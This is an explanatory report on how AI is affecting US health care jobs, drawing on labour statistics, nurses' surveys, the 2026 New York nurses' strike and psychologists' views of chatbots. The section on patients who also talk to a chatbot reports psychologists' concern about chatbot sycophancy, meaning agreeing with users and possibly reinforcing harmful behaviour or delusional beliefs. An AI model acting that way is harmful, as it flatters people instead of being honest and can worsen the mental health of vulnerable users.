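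Health care, excluding social assistance, had 18.6 million jobs. It added 17,000 in November 2026, compared with an average of 30,000 a month over the previous year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported. The monthly average in 2022 was 49,000, according to Staffing Industry Analysts' *US adds 55,000 healthcare jobs in December*. Single months can mislead because strikers drop out of the payroll count and then return to it, which largely explains why health care lost 32,900 jobs in February 2026 and gained 80,400 in March.

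*Health care job growth bolsters sagging labor market* (Miller and Daly, 2026) compares health care with the rest of the economy up to July 2026.

| 12 months to | Health care | All other industries | Health care's share of net growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | +467,500 | +326,500 | 59% |
| July 2026 | +391,900 | −75,900 | 124% |

Health care's share of net job growth rose above 100% because other industries lost jobs, even though health care grew more slowly than the year before. The same effect appears in state tax records, which cover nearly every US job. ADP Research's *Health care is reshaping the labor market* (2026) reports that education and health services account for more than three in four private-sector jobs added since 2023.

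Health care employment was growing long before generative AI. Health care's share of US payroll jobs rose from about 7.3% in January 1990 to 11.4% in August 2025, according to Reese (2025) in *Healthcare's Employment Growth Clouded by Immigration Crackdown, Medicaid Cuts*. Frogner (2026) notes in *Behind US Health Care Job Growth* that the sector has added jobs steadily even through large economic shocks.

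### Slower hiring

Health care employment is still rising, but employers now hire much less than they did a year ago. The table gives monthly rates as shares of employment, except the openings rate, which is a share of employment plus openings.

| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance: job openings | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| Health care and social assistance: hires | 4.0% | 2.9% |
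| Health care and social assistance: resignations | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Health care and social assistance: layoffs and discharges | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| All other industries: hires | 3.2% | 3.3% |

The lower hiring rate meant more than 200,000 fewer hires in June 2026. Most of the drop matches a fall in resignations, which left employers with fewer posts to refill. Layoffs did not change, but the sector now hires at a lower rate than the rest of the economy, which matters most to new graduates. The rates for March, April and May were about as low, so June was not unusual. Employers have also cut hiring rather than staff in office jobs exposed to AI, but the health care figures do not separate occupations and provide no evidence of a link to AI.

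Average hourly earnings in health care rose by 2.2% in the year to June 2026, compared with 3.6% in other industries. After inflation, health care earnings fell by 1.3%. A worsening staff shortage would normally push pay up. However, the average could also have slowed because employment grew fastest in low-paid home care. Home health agencies added 86,900 jobs in the year to July, a rise of 4.8%.

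### Nurses, aides and therapists

Monthly job figures are grouped by industry, so those for health care include hospital cleaners but not school nurses. BLS publishes yearly figures by occupation in its Occupational Outlook Handbook, a career guide. The table gives job counts for 2022 and 2024, median pay for May 2024, and the growth BLS projected in 2025 for the decade to 2034.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2022 | Jobs, 2024 | Median pay | Projected growth, 2024–34 |
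|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | 3.17 million | 3.39 million | $93,600 | 5% |
| Nursing assistants | about 1.3 million | about 1.4 million | $39,530 | 2% |
| Home health and personal care aides | 3.72 million | 4.35 million | $34,900 | 17% |
| Psychologists | 196,000 | 204,000 | $94,310 | 6% |
| Substance abuse, behavioural disorder and mental health counsellors | 388,000 | 484,000 | $59,190 | 17% |

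Every occupation in the table grew in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Counsellors grew by about 25%, aides by 17%, nurses by 7% and psychologists by 4%. The underlying employer survey pools three years of responses, so two-year changes are rough estimates, which probably partly explains the jump for counsellors. The job counts include self-employed people, but the pay figures exclude them and so miss much of private therapy practice.

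The closest monthly series for therapists covers the offices of health practitioners other than doctors and dentists, a group that includes mental health practices, physiotherapists and optometrists. These offices had 1.0 million jobs in February 2020 and 1.35 million in July 2026, a rise of 35%. Growth slowed from about 68,500 jobs in the year to July 2025 to 40,300 in the year after. The count excludes therapists in solo practice with no employees.

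Unemployment in education and health services was 3.0% in October 2026, compared with 3.7% for all private employees outside farming and 6.4% in the information industry, which includes publishing, telecommunications and software companies.

### Projections for 2025 to 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics released its latest annual ten-year projections, *Employment Projections* (2026), on August 27. The report projects that private health care and social assistance will grow by 9.5% and add more than 2.2 million jobs by 2035, about 37% of all the jobs the economy is projected to gain.

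| Group or occupation | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|
| All jobs | +3.5% |
| Nurse practitioners | +41.0% |
| Health care support, such as aides and nursing assistants | +13.3% |
| Health care practitioners and technical staff, such as nurses | +8.0% |
| Community and social service, including counsellors | +7.4% |
| Computer and mathematical | +7.3% |
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% |

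In the previous round of projections, jobs for nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs) were expected to grow by 40% and jobs for counsellors by 17%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *12 fastest-growing healthcare jobs by 2034*. Computer occupations, where the evidence of lost openings for young people is strongest, are expected to grow about as fast as community and social service jobs.

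The BLS forecast of 2.2 million more care jobs over ten years works out to about 18,000 a month. Health care and social assistance added about 43,000 a month in the year to October 2026, so the forecast implies that growth will slow by more than half.

#### How BLS allows for AI

BLS starts its employment projections from the size of the future labour force and assumes full employment in the final year. It then projects output and jobs in each industry, and divides each industry's jobs among occupations. Analysts account for technology mainly at this last step, by changing the share of an industry's jobs they expect an occupation to have.

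A group of clinics with 10,000 jobs might employ 400 medical secretaries, or 4% of its staff. If the clinics grow by 10% and the share stays the same, they will employ 440 secretaries. If analysts expect software to cut the share by a tenth, to 3.6%, they would project 396, so the occupation would shrink slightly even though its industry grows.

The projections assume full employment, so they could not show mass unemployment from AI even if it were coming. They also cannot show a general shortage of workers, because the method makes labour supply and demand match. If AI raised productivity at the same rate in every industry, projected employment would not change, because the model would turn the whole gain into extra output.

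BLS assumes that technology will advance at about its historical pace, and its analysts adjust for AI only where they see convincing evidence. BLS slides describe how analysts used published exposure scores to choose which occupations to study. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) explain the approach in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, using case studies of computing, legal, business and engineering jobs from the 2023–33 round. Most of the changes in the latest round are in similar fields (computing, media, business administration and law), according to BLS's factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

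The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) bases its projected job growth for nurses and counsellors on ageing and chronic illness, and has mostly not tried to estimate how AI will affect clinical work. The projections are therefore weak evidence against the fear that AI will displace these workers. BLS also warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

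#### How earlier projections fared

BLS published projections for 2014 to 2024 in December 2015, and the outcome is now known.

| | Jobs in 2014 | Projected for 2024 | Actual 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 150.5 million | 160.3 million | 170.0 million |
| Registered nurses | 2.75 million | 3.19 million | 3.39 million |
| Home health and personal care aides | 2.68 million | 3.49 million | 4.35 million |

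BLS correctly projected that health care employment would grow, but the growth was much larger than it expected. Employment of aides rose by about 1.7 million, about twice the 0.8 million BLS projected, though changes in how it classifies home care may explain part of the difference. BLS also underestimated total employment across the economy by nearly ten million jobs, so its error for nurses mostly reflects an economy that grew faster than it assumed.

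### Transcriptionists, coders and medical secretaries

Medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recorded notes, are the clearest case of a health job that technology has reduced. BLS counted about 95,000 in 2010 and expected their number to grow 6% by 2020. Instead, it fell 40% by 2016, to about 57,000. Speech recognition had improved, doctors had begun typing directly into electronic records, and some hospitals had sent the work abroad.

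Most of that fall came years before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot have caused it. Generative AI may eliminate the remaining jobs, though, since software can now listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note. In 2025 BLS projected a further decline of only about 5% by 2034, which looks cautious given the earlier fall. The 2010 forecast wrongly predicted growth, and the current one may err for the same reason, because methods that rely on past trends tend to react late when a technology starts to take over an occupation's main task.

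Employment of medical coders, who translate diagnoses and treatments into the codes insurers use to pay claims, has not fallen in the same way. BLS includes them among medical records specialists, who had about 195,000 jobs and median pay of $50,250 in 2024, and it projected 7% growth by 2034. These workers are in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI in the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Coding consists almost entirely of reading text and applying rules, so the projection depends heavily on BLS's cautious assumptions about AI's effects.

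The number of medical secretaries is growing fast. The job is one of 18 highly exposed to AI that the Daily Herald reported on, using BLS data for the year to May 2025. Employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6%, the second annual fall in a row, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service representatives alone lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%.

The two groups do much of the same work, such as answering calls, booking appointments and updating records. AI can do as much of it in a clinic as in a call centre, so the difference probably comes from demand. More patients mean more appointments to book, and so far this has outweighed any time that software saves. But Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, found that health companies' adverts for jobs outside care have slowed.

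### The radiology forecast

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. By 2025, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, more than for any other branch of medicine.

Radiologists did not lose work. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that vacancy rates were at a record high and that training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year. Average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

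Several things kept radiologists busy. Most of the AI products look for one kind of finding, such as a stroke or a lung nodule, while a radiologist has to notice any abnormality. Software that did well on one hospital's scans often did worse on another's. Reading images also took up only about a third of radiologists' working time in one study that Mousa cites, and the rest went to tasks such as talking to other doctors and supervising scans. The number of scans kept rising too, so faster reading helped hospitals work through a backlog.

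If the US had followed the advice to stop training radiologists, it would now have about 5,000 fewer of them. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so those who entered training from 2017 began to finish in 2022, at more than a thousand a year. Hospitals already struggle to fill radiology posts.

Radiology is weaker evidence about the next ten years, because the software of the late 2010s did narrow tasks, while newer models can interpret many kinds of image and also write the report. Still, it shows how much a job can grow while AI improves at its best-known task, if demand rises and the other tasks still need a doctor. Nurses do more physical work than radiologists, which should protect them further. Therapists do less, and their main task is conversation, so they may be less protected.

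### Nursing vacancies in England

England had a similar shortage of nurses, which quickly reversed. In September 2022 the National Health Service (NHS) in England had about 47,500 vacant nursing posts, 11.9% of the total. By spring 2025 the vacancy rate had fallen to around 6%. That summer many newly qualified nurses and midwives could not find a post, and in August 2025 the government announced a "graduate guarantee" that let hospitals recruit them before a vacancy formally arose.

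NHS hospitals had recruited heavily abroad, fewer nurses were leaving, and budgets were tight. These causes are enough to explain the change without AI, but a new nurse facing a poor job market might still blame AI if AI arrived at the same time.

Vacancy rates also need careful interpretation, because a vacancy is an unfilled funded post. A hospital with 100 funded posts and 88 nurses has a vacancy rate of 12%. Hiring six nurses would lower the rate to 6%, but cutting six vacant posts would lower it to about 6.4% without adding any nurses. Patients may need as much care as before, but the reported shortage would be smaller.

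### What rising employment can hide

Demand for health care in the US has risen strongly since 2022, so employment in the sector would have grown even if AI had begun to save staff time. According to S&P Global (2026), the number of Americans turning 65, when most qualify for Medicare (public health insurance for older people), peaks in 2026. Demand for care will keep rising after that, because people born in 1961, the peak year, will not turn 80 until 2041.

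Health care employment grew by about 2.2% in the year to July 2026. That growth could reflect more patients, more staff hours per patient, or a rise in one that outweighed a fall in the other.

| Growth in patients | Change in staff hours per patient | Growth in staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | none | 2.2% |
| 3.2% | −1% | 2.2% |
| 4.3% | −2% | 2.2% |

In the second row, employers would have about 180,000 fewer jobs than if each patient had taken as long as before. No one would have lost a job, and the monthly reports would look the same as in the first row.

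A shortage can also hide an effect of AI on jobs if vacancies fall while staff numbers stay the same. Suppose a hospital needs 100 nurses and can find only 92. If AI saves 5% of nursing time, the hospital needs 95, so its vacancies fall from eight to three. Its current nurses are as secure as before, but newcomers have fewer openings. Shortages are common enough for this to matter. Fortune (2026) cites a government forecast that the US will be 8% short of nurses by 2028. The fall in health care openings between 2025 and 2026 fits this account, but it fits lower staff turnover at least as well.

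Health care hiring could slow for reasons other than AI. Reese reports that economists expected cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and tighter immigration rules to slow hiring. If a clinic loses Medicaid income and adopts an AI scribe in the same year, its payroll records cannot be used to tell whether the lost income or the scribe kept it from replacing a nurse who left. A shortage of workers could also slow hiring, since many care jobs require a licence and immigrants fill many of the others.

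Researchers could separate these causes by comparing nursing hours per patient at hospitals that adopted AI early and similar hospitals that adopted it late, as Raymond and Dillon did for programmers. Monthly BLS employment totals cannot separate the causes, but they do show that any loss of care jobs to AI up to late 2026 has been smaller than the growth in demand.

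## What nurses fear and what they have bargained for

Nurses see on every shift how AI changes the work inside hospitals, and employment totals don't measure those changes. Several companies and unions have surveyed nurses about them. Their worries fall into three groups: harm to patients, loss of skill and independent judgment, and loss of jobs.

### Patient safety first, job loss seventh

AMN Healthcare, a company that supplies hospitals with temporary nurses, emailed a questionnaire to registered nurses across the US in January and February 2025 and received 12,171 responses. The company asked nurses familiar with AI in health care to pick their three biggest concerns about it (*Nursing in Transition*, 2025).

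| Concern | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Patient safety | 45% |
| Diminished connection with patients | 40% |
| Lack of empathy | 36% |
| Data privacy and security | 33% |
| Ethical issues | 31% |
| Biases in algorithms | 29% |
| Job replacement | 26% |
| False notifications | 25% |
| Regulatory and legal challenges | 20% |
| Learning new technology | 15% |

The 26% includes only nurses who put job loss among their top three concerns. It leaves out nurses who worry about losing their jobs but worry more about patients, privacy and bias. If nurses had picked three of the ten concerns at random, 30% would have picked job replacement, slightly more than did. AMN's summary page doesn't mention the top-three limit and reports that 26% "are concerned AI will replace their job".

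The question also went to only a minority of respondents, leaving out nurses who knew little about AI and may fear it more. According to AMN Healthcare, 28% of respondents called themselves familiar or very familiar with AI in health care, and 46% called themselves unfamiliar. If only the 28% answered, about 3,400 nurses did, and roughly 890 of them chose job replacement.

AMN's list had no option for losing skill or autonomy, which nurses raise often when they can answer in their own words. In a comment on a 2026 survey by Nurse.org, a news and careers website, one nurse wrote that AI and algorithms had left nurses with "a task job as opposed to a career". Nurse.org's *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* (2026) lists three themes that recurred in the comments: the erosion of clinical judgment, exclusion from decisions about AI, and a suspicion that the tools serve efficiency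 more than patients.

National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, asked 2,300 members about AI in early 2024. About half said their employer used an algorithm to rate patients' acuity (how ill they are and how much care they need), according to the union's magazine, *National Nurse* (2024). Of these nurses, 69% said the ratings did not match their own. The union campaigns against such tools and surveyed only its members. The survey also did not compare either rating with what happened to the patients, so it does not show which was right.

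### Users and watchers

Incredible Health's *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026) covers fear of job loss more directly. The company, which runs a job marketplace for nurses and sells AI agents to hospitals, surveyed 2,240 US nurses and found that the share using AI at work had risen from 15% to 44% in a year. Among regular users, 37% were less worried about AI taking their job than a year earlier. Among nurses who only watched colleagues use it, 12% were less worried and nearly half were more worried. The company concluded that "the more nurses use AI, the less they fear it".

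The comparison cannot show that, because nurses chose whether to use AI. Imagine 100 nurses, 23 of whom become less worried because their hospital promises not to cut jobs. Sixteen of these 23 start using AI, as do 28 of the other 77. Of the 44 users, 16 (36%) are less worried, compared with seven (about 13%) of the 56 non-users. These figures are almost the same as the survey's, even though using AI changed nobody's mind in this example.

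Differences in nurses' jobs could also explain the gap. In Nurse.org's survey, 55% of nurse educators and 49% of nurses in management had used AI in the past 30 days, compared with 15% in intensive care and 8% in long-term care. Educators and managers may feel secure for reasons unrelated to AI. In Gallup's February 2026 poll of US workers in general, the relationship ran the other way, with frequent AI users fearing replacement more than other workers did.

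Incredible Health also asked nurses whether their worry had changed, rather than how worried they were. A nurse who was terrified last year and is anxious now counts as less worried, while one who never worried does not. To find out whether using AI reduces fear, researchers would have to question the same nurses before and after a hospital introduces a tool, ideally on wards that receive it in random order.

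### Why estimates of use differ

Other surveys from the same months give lower figures for AI use.

| Survey | Nurses | Share using AI | Surveyor's commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incredible Health, 2026 | 2,240 in the US | 44% | Sells hiring services and AI agents to hospitals |
| Elsevier, December 2025 to February 2026 | 692, in a survey covering 118 countries | 41% | Publishes medical literature and sells AI reference tools |
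| Nurse.org, February to March 2026 | 2,090 in the US | 25% | Needs nurses to visit its website |

Nurse.org recruited respondents for its *2026 State of Nursing Survey* through its website, email list and social media, and warns that the results do not represent all US nurses. The respondents are old for a survey of working people, with 44% aged 55 or over, and older nurses use AI less. But only 35% of those aged 25 to 29 had used AI, so age does not explain the whole gap with Incredible Health.

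Differences in wording probably explain much of the remaining gap. Nurse.org counted only nurses who had themselves used AI or automated tools on the job in the previous 30 days, and 7% were not sure whether they had. Incredible Health describes its 44% as use at work, but the uses it lists include job searches and interview practice. Of the users it surveyed, 65% used a general assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT, and about a third used a tool made for health care.

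TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* (2026) reports an Elsevier survey in which 57% of doctors used AI, a higher share than among nurses. The 692 nurses come from a sample spread over 118 countries, so the figure for nurses cannot describe nursing in any one of them. Four in five agreed that AI will not replace clinicians but will become a critical assistant within five to ten years. A nurse could accept both predictions and still expect hospitals to employ fewer nurses.

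Trust also varies with the wording of the question. In Elsevier's survey, 42% of nurses thought AI tools trustworthy. In Nurse.org's, 22% trusted them to support safe patient care in their own workplace, 39% distrusted them and 39% were unsure. Among Nurse.org's respondents who had used AI, 53% trusted it, compared with 12% of those who had not. As with fear, this may mean that using AI builds trust or that nurses who trust AI are more likely to use it.

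### Erosion by degrees

The unions mostly warn of gradual job loss, not sudden dismissal. In a statement to the US Senate, Bonnie Castillo, executive director of National Nurses United, wrote that employers were using AI to replace registered nurses, who exercise independent judgment, with cheaper staff who follow an algorithm's instructions.

The argument starts with software that advises nurses, for example by flagging a patient at risk of infection. The hospital then expects nurses to follow the advice or justify departing from it. Once the software makes the judgments, a less qualified worker can do the remaining work for less pay. New nurses who have always had the software also never learn to manage without it. Joe-Ann Fergus, head of the Massachusetts Nurses Association, makes this last point to Cuffari (2026) in *US Nursing Strikes Highlight Systemic Challenges*, warning of clinicians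 who "cannot truly question the output".

In *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), Cathy Kennedy, a president of National Nurses United, traces this worry to the early 2000s. Kaiser Permanente, the California hospital group where she worked, introduced electronic health records in 2004. Hospitals now use such systems to help decide when to discharge patients and how many staff a ward needs.

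When staffing depends on acuity ratings, a dispute about judgment can become one about jobs. On a ward of 24 patients, one nurse might be able to look after three very ill patients or six others. If nurses rate 12 patients as very ill, the ward needs six nurses, four for those patients and two for the rest. If the software rates only six as very ill, the ward needs five nurses, two for those patients and three for the rest. The hospital then rosters one nurse fewer on every shift without dismissing anybody.

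Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists, reported that some managers also use AI to schedule shifts with no overlap, so the outgoing nurse's report reaches the next nurse only electronically. *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026), Jacobin's reprint of the article, describes what nurses lose, such as the chance to ask questions and hear about a patient's family. With two shift changes a day, ending a half-hour overlap at each saves one paid hour per post per day. A hospital with 100 nurses on duty at all times would save 36,500 hours a year, about the working time of 19 full-time nurses.

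Nobody has yet measured how common such savings are, and the unions rely on members' reports and individual cases. State licensing laws limit the argument's third step, since they generally reserve tasks such as a patient's first assessment for registered nurses. The number of registered nurses has kept rising, but a hospital could hire more of them and still give them a shrinking part of the care. The share of care hours they provide would therefore be better evidence of erosion than total employment.

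### Relief from paperwork

Hospital managers defend AI by pointing to the shortage of nurses. More than 100,000 US nurses left work during the COVID-19 pandemic by one estimate, and the government expected more than 190,000 openings a year through 2032, according to Euronews (2025). Administrators in the article describe AI as a way to help nurses gather information and communicate with patients, not to take over care. Cuffari describes ambient scribes, which listen to a nurse's conversation with a patient and draft the record, and scheduling software, which predicts how many patients will arrive so that managers can roster enough staff.

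In AMN's survey, 52% of nurses said that cutting documentation would be extremely effective in improving their working conditions, 63% said the same of having fewer patients per nurse, and only 17% said it of bringing AI into nursing. But Pat Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), complained in a column that she had heard nurses repeat "our bosses' line" that automation and virtual nursing could solve understaffing.

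Evidence on whether AI saves nurses time is mixed. In Nurse.org's survey, 56% of AI users said it had reduced their time on documentation and administration. But half of the regular AI users surveyed by Incredible Health said their latest use had saved little or no time. Training seems to help, since 24% of trained users saved more than an hour a day, compared with 16% of untrained users. However, hospitals that train staff may also buy better tools. Nurses have to check notes that AI writes because they remain liable for errors.

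The same software can give nurses more time for patients or lead to job cuts, depending on how each hospital uses the time saved. Mills Rodrigo reports that Hippocratic AI, working with Nvidia, offers virtual nurses at $9 an hour, compared with about $40 for a registered nurse. This comparison makes the software look like a better deal than it is, because an agent that talks to patients does only part of a nurse's job.

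### The New York City strike

Nearly 15,000 NYSNA members walked out on January 12, 2026, at hospitals run by three large private systems, Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian. It was the largest and longest nurses' strike in New York City's history. Some picketers carried signs reading "Ask for a real nurse" and "Pay me like one of your AI robots".

About 10,500 striking nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified new three-year contracts on February 11, according to *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards* (Marcelo and Peltz, 2026). The remaining 4,200 or so, at NewYork-Presbyterian, rejected a similar proposal from mediators and ended their 41-day strike on February 21, when 93% of those voting accepted a contract.

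Staffing and pay mattered more than AI. NYSNA (2025) called safe staffing the "No. 1 issue" when it launched its campaign. The union put AI under the right to a "real nurse", one of five points in its platform. NYSNA's *After 41 Days, Historic Nurse Strike Ends* (2026) listed AI safeguards fifth among the gains, behind staffing, health benefits, protection from violence and protection for immigrant patients and nurses.

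The course of the talks also suggests that hospitals found AI clauses easier to concede than money or staff. NYSNA's *Four NYC Safety-Net Hospitals Reach Tentative Agreements on a New Contract* shows that four hospitals serving mainly poorer patients had accepted the union's model AI wording before the strike began. NewYork-Presbyterian's nurses later turned down a proposal similar to deals that already included AI protections, so a lack of such protections was probably not why they stayed on strike.

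The pay deal was a compromise. Nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai will get raises of 4% in March 2026, 4% in March 2027, 1% in January 2028 and 3% in July 2028, according to Gothamist's *Striking NYC nurses reach tentative contract agreements at Mt Sinai and Montefiore*. The raises compound to about 12.5%, compared with 18% in the previous contract. Hospital leaders called the union's demands too costly and denied trying to weaken health benefits, according to HealthDay (2026). They also said care had continued safely with temporary nurses, some of whom earned nearly $10,000 a week, but some patients reported postponed operations and missed appointments.

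### What the AI clauses require

The union described the AI safeguards as the first in these nurses' contracts, but they were not the first in the state. In 2025, nurses at South Shore University Hospital on Long Island had won the right to review AI before their hospital introduces it, Kane wrote. The clauses differ between the three systems.

| Hospital system | What the employer agreed to |
|---|---|
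| Montefiore | Not to require AI that conflicts with or overrides nurses' reasonable clinical decisions; to meet the union if AI reduces staffing or undermines nurses' ability to provide care |
| Mount Sinai | To use AI to support nurses; to notify the union before introducing technology that affects their practice |
| NewYork-Presbyterian | To meet the union and discuss ways to avoid the effect if AI "directly causes" a fall in staff numbers |

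Montefiore's first promise addresses the erosion argument. If a sepsis alarm calls for a blood test that a nurse thinks is unnecessary, the hospital cannot make her follow the alarm against her reasonable judgment. The clause does not stop the hospital from abolishing her job.

The staffing clauses are weaker. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which opposed the settlement and accuses the union of betraying its members, points out that NewYork-Presbyterian promised only to "meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". Its reading of this clause is still sound, because the hospital has to talk but may then cut the posts anyway. The union also has to show that AI directly caused the loss, which is seldom easy.

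Staffing ratios, which the nurses fought for on other grounds, probably protect more jobs from AI than the AI clauses do. If a contract requires one nurse for every five patients, a ward of 30 patients needs six nurses on each shift, however much time software saves. Without the ratio, a 20% saving in time per patient would let the hospital manage with five nurses. Hospitals can also be penalized for breaching the ratios. The union said an arbitrator awarded nearly $400,000 in February 2026 to nurses at a NewYork-Presbyterian children's hospital who had worked short-staffed in 2023 and 2024.

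But ratios cover only nurses who have patients assigned to them, and the first dispute over the AI clauses concerned nurses who did not.

### Twelve jobs at Montefiore

On May 28, 2026, about three and a half months after the Montefiore contract took effect, the hospital wrote to 12 registered nurses to say it would eliminate their positions in 45 days. They worked in utilization review, reading patients' charts and making the case to insurers that treatment was medically necessary. In *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), NYSNA accused Montefiore of breaching the new contract by replacing the nurses with AI-powered software from Datavant, a health data company.

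Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, had worked at Montefiore for 39 years. In The Real News Network's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them*, she said that she and her colleagues first used the Datavant tool to help with the backlog of cases from the strike. When the caseload returned to normal, managers told them to keep using it, and the layoffs followed.

Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026) reported that Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and described the technology as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Ajita Mathew, another of the nurses, said management had told them that somebody would click on the relevant parts of a patient's chart and send them to the insurer. She was not sure whether that would be a nurse or a machine. Datavant calls itself an AI platform on its website.

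The nurses filed a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, because Montefiore had not met with the union about the change. Hospital executives replied that they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply. If an arbitrator accepted that argument, a hospital could avoid the clause by outsourcing the work without asking how the contractor does it. A clause that required the hospital to find out, or that covered all outsourced work, would prevent this.

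The nurses later filed a second grievance because they suspect that managers are doing some of the work Datavant was supposed to take over. If they are right, the software did less than the hospital expected, some union work moved to managers, and AI only partly explains the loss of the 12 posts.

A separate part of the contract lets displaced nurses use their seniority to claim other posts in the hospital, and some have chosen to retire instead. Government figures may therefore never record most of the 12 as unemployed. The 12 are also fewer than one in a thousand of the nurses who went on strike. They mostly read records and wrote to insurers, which language models do far better than bedside care. The case is therefore better evidence about nurses in office posts than about those on the wards.

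## What psychotherapists fear and what chatbots can do

Clinical researchers have begun testing with patients how well chatbots do a psychotherapist's work, which exposure scores cannot measure. Professional bodies have asked therapists how much AI worries them.

### Psychologists' use of AI and worry about jobs

In September 2025, the American Psychological Association surveyed 1,742 licensed psychologists who treat patients. Their use of AI had nearly doubled in a year, and their worry about jobs had also risen, according to *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

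| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Had used AI at work | 29% | 56% |
| Used it monthly | 11% | 29% |
| Concerned about job replacement | 27% | 38% |

The article calls the item "job replacement", which is weaker than "fear job loss". A psychologist with a full practice could worry that AI will replace trainees or colleagues without expecting to lose any patients. Among the psychologists, 92% had some concern about AI, and far more worried about data breaches (67%), harm to society (64%) and biased output (63%) than about job replacement. Nurses also ranked job loss below harm to patients.

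Chan and Stolle also reported 38% for APA's separate poll of workers in all fields. The match with the psychologists' figure is a coincidence, because the workers' figure had not changed since 2023, while the psychologists' rose by 11 points in a year.

Psychologists mostly use AI for office work. Among those who use it, 52% used it to help with writing and 32% to summarise articles or notes, while only 8% used it to support a diagnosis. These uses complement their work, but use and worry rose together among psychologists as a group. Incredible Health, by contrast, concluded from its survey of nurses that using AI reduces fear.

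A survey of 766 mental health professionals in 30 countries found a similar level of use, 54.6%, according to ICT&health's *Half of psychotherapists use chatbots not built for therapy* (2026). Most of the users chose ChatGPT.

Psychiatrists are medical doctors who can prescribe drugs, so they depend less on conversation for their income. The American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) covers more than 2,000 of them in the US and Canada, who responded in January. Of these, 40% called AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional methods, and 38% expected it to make professionals more effective. Most thought AI would be useful for treating anxiety (59%) and depression (54%), two of the most common reasons for seeing a therapist, but 59% thought it would not be useful for eating disorders.

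### Patients who also talk to a chatbot

APA ran another survey in April 2026, this time about patients. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*, reports that 77% of the 1,242 psychologists who responded had patients who talked to them about using AI for mental health. Of the respondents, 39% had at least one patient who had tried to self-diagnose with AI, and 35% had patients who used it as an additional therapist.

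These percentages are shares of psychologists with at least one such patient. If every psychologist saw 30 patients and one patient in 20 mentioned using AI, about 79% of psychologists would have at least one patient who mentioned it, close to the survey's 77%. By the same arithmetic, the 35% would require only about one patient in 70 to use a chatbot as an extra therapist. The true shares of patients may be higher, because some don't tell their therapist, but the survey is compatible with such use being rare among people already in treatment.

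The response rate was also low. About 6% of the 19,727 eligible psychologists who received APA's invitation completed the questionnaire. Psychologists with strong views on chatbots, or with a troubling case to report, were probably more likely to take part.

Almost all of those who did (97%) agreed that chatbots might reinforce harmful behaviour or delusional beliefs, and 94% said that current chatbots cannot treat psychological conditions with enough nuance. A common complaint is *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. In Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, Mitch Prinstein, a science adviser to APA, contrasts this with therapy, which "naturally involves gentle friction".

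Only 24% of psychologists agreed that patients will one day prefer chatbots to human professionals. Across two APA surveys seven months apart, more psychologists were concerned about job replacement than expected patients to prefer chatbots. The surveys reached different people, but both results make sense if some psychologists think insurers and employers, rather than patients, will decide whether to switch.

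Early-career psychologists, who had earned their doctorates in the past ten years, were less likely than their seniors to believe that clinicians could use these tools safely. Because the question was about safety, it does not show whether they fear more for their jobs. In the 2025 survey, 51% of early-career psychologists felt burned out, compared with 16% of late-career psychologists.

Two European surveys from autumn 2026 had similar results with much smaller samples. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) describes a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists. Seven in ten were concerned about clients using AI for mental health support, and 76% said it was worsening clients' wellbeing. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven points. The 49% in the headline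 is the reported rise in patients using AI over 12 months. Few practitioners count such patients, so the figure is at best a rough impression.

*The Third in the Room*, a survey published in November by the therapy platform It's Complicated, covers 300 therapists and 324 clients and people seeking therapy across Europe. *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) reports that 72% of the therapists had at least one client who had talked about using AI for mental health, up from 65% a year earlier. If the earlier sample was about the same size, the seven-point rise could be due to chance. The anonymous questionnaire was open to anyone, so it probably attracted people interested in AI.

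The clients' answers are more worrying for therapists. Among clients who used AI, 47% found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist, and 13% found it harder. In a 2025 US survey by the training organisation Sentio, more than a third of chatbot users who had also seen a human therapist rated the chatbot as more helpful, and only about a quarter rated it as less helpful. Balick, a psychotherapist who gives talks on the subject, writes that this finding makes audiences of therapists most nervous. The sample probably leaves out people who tried a chatbot and soon gave up, which would bias the result in the chatbots' favour. People can also feel helped without recovering, and only clinical trials can measure recovery.

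### Trials against no treatment

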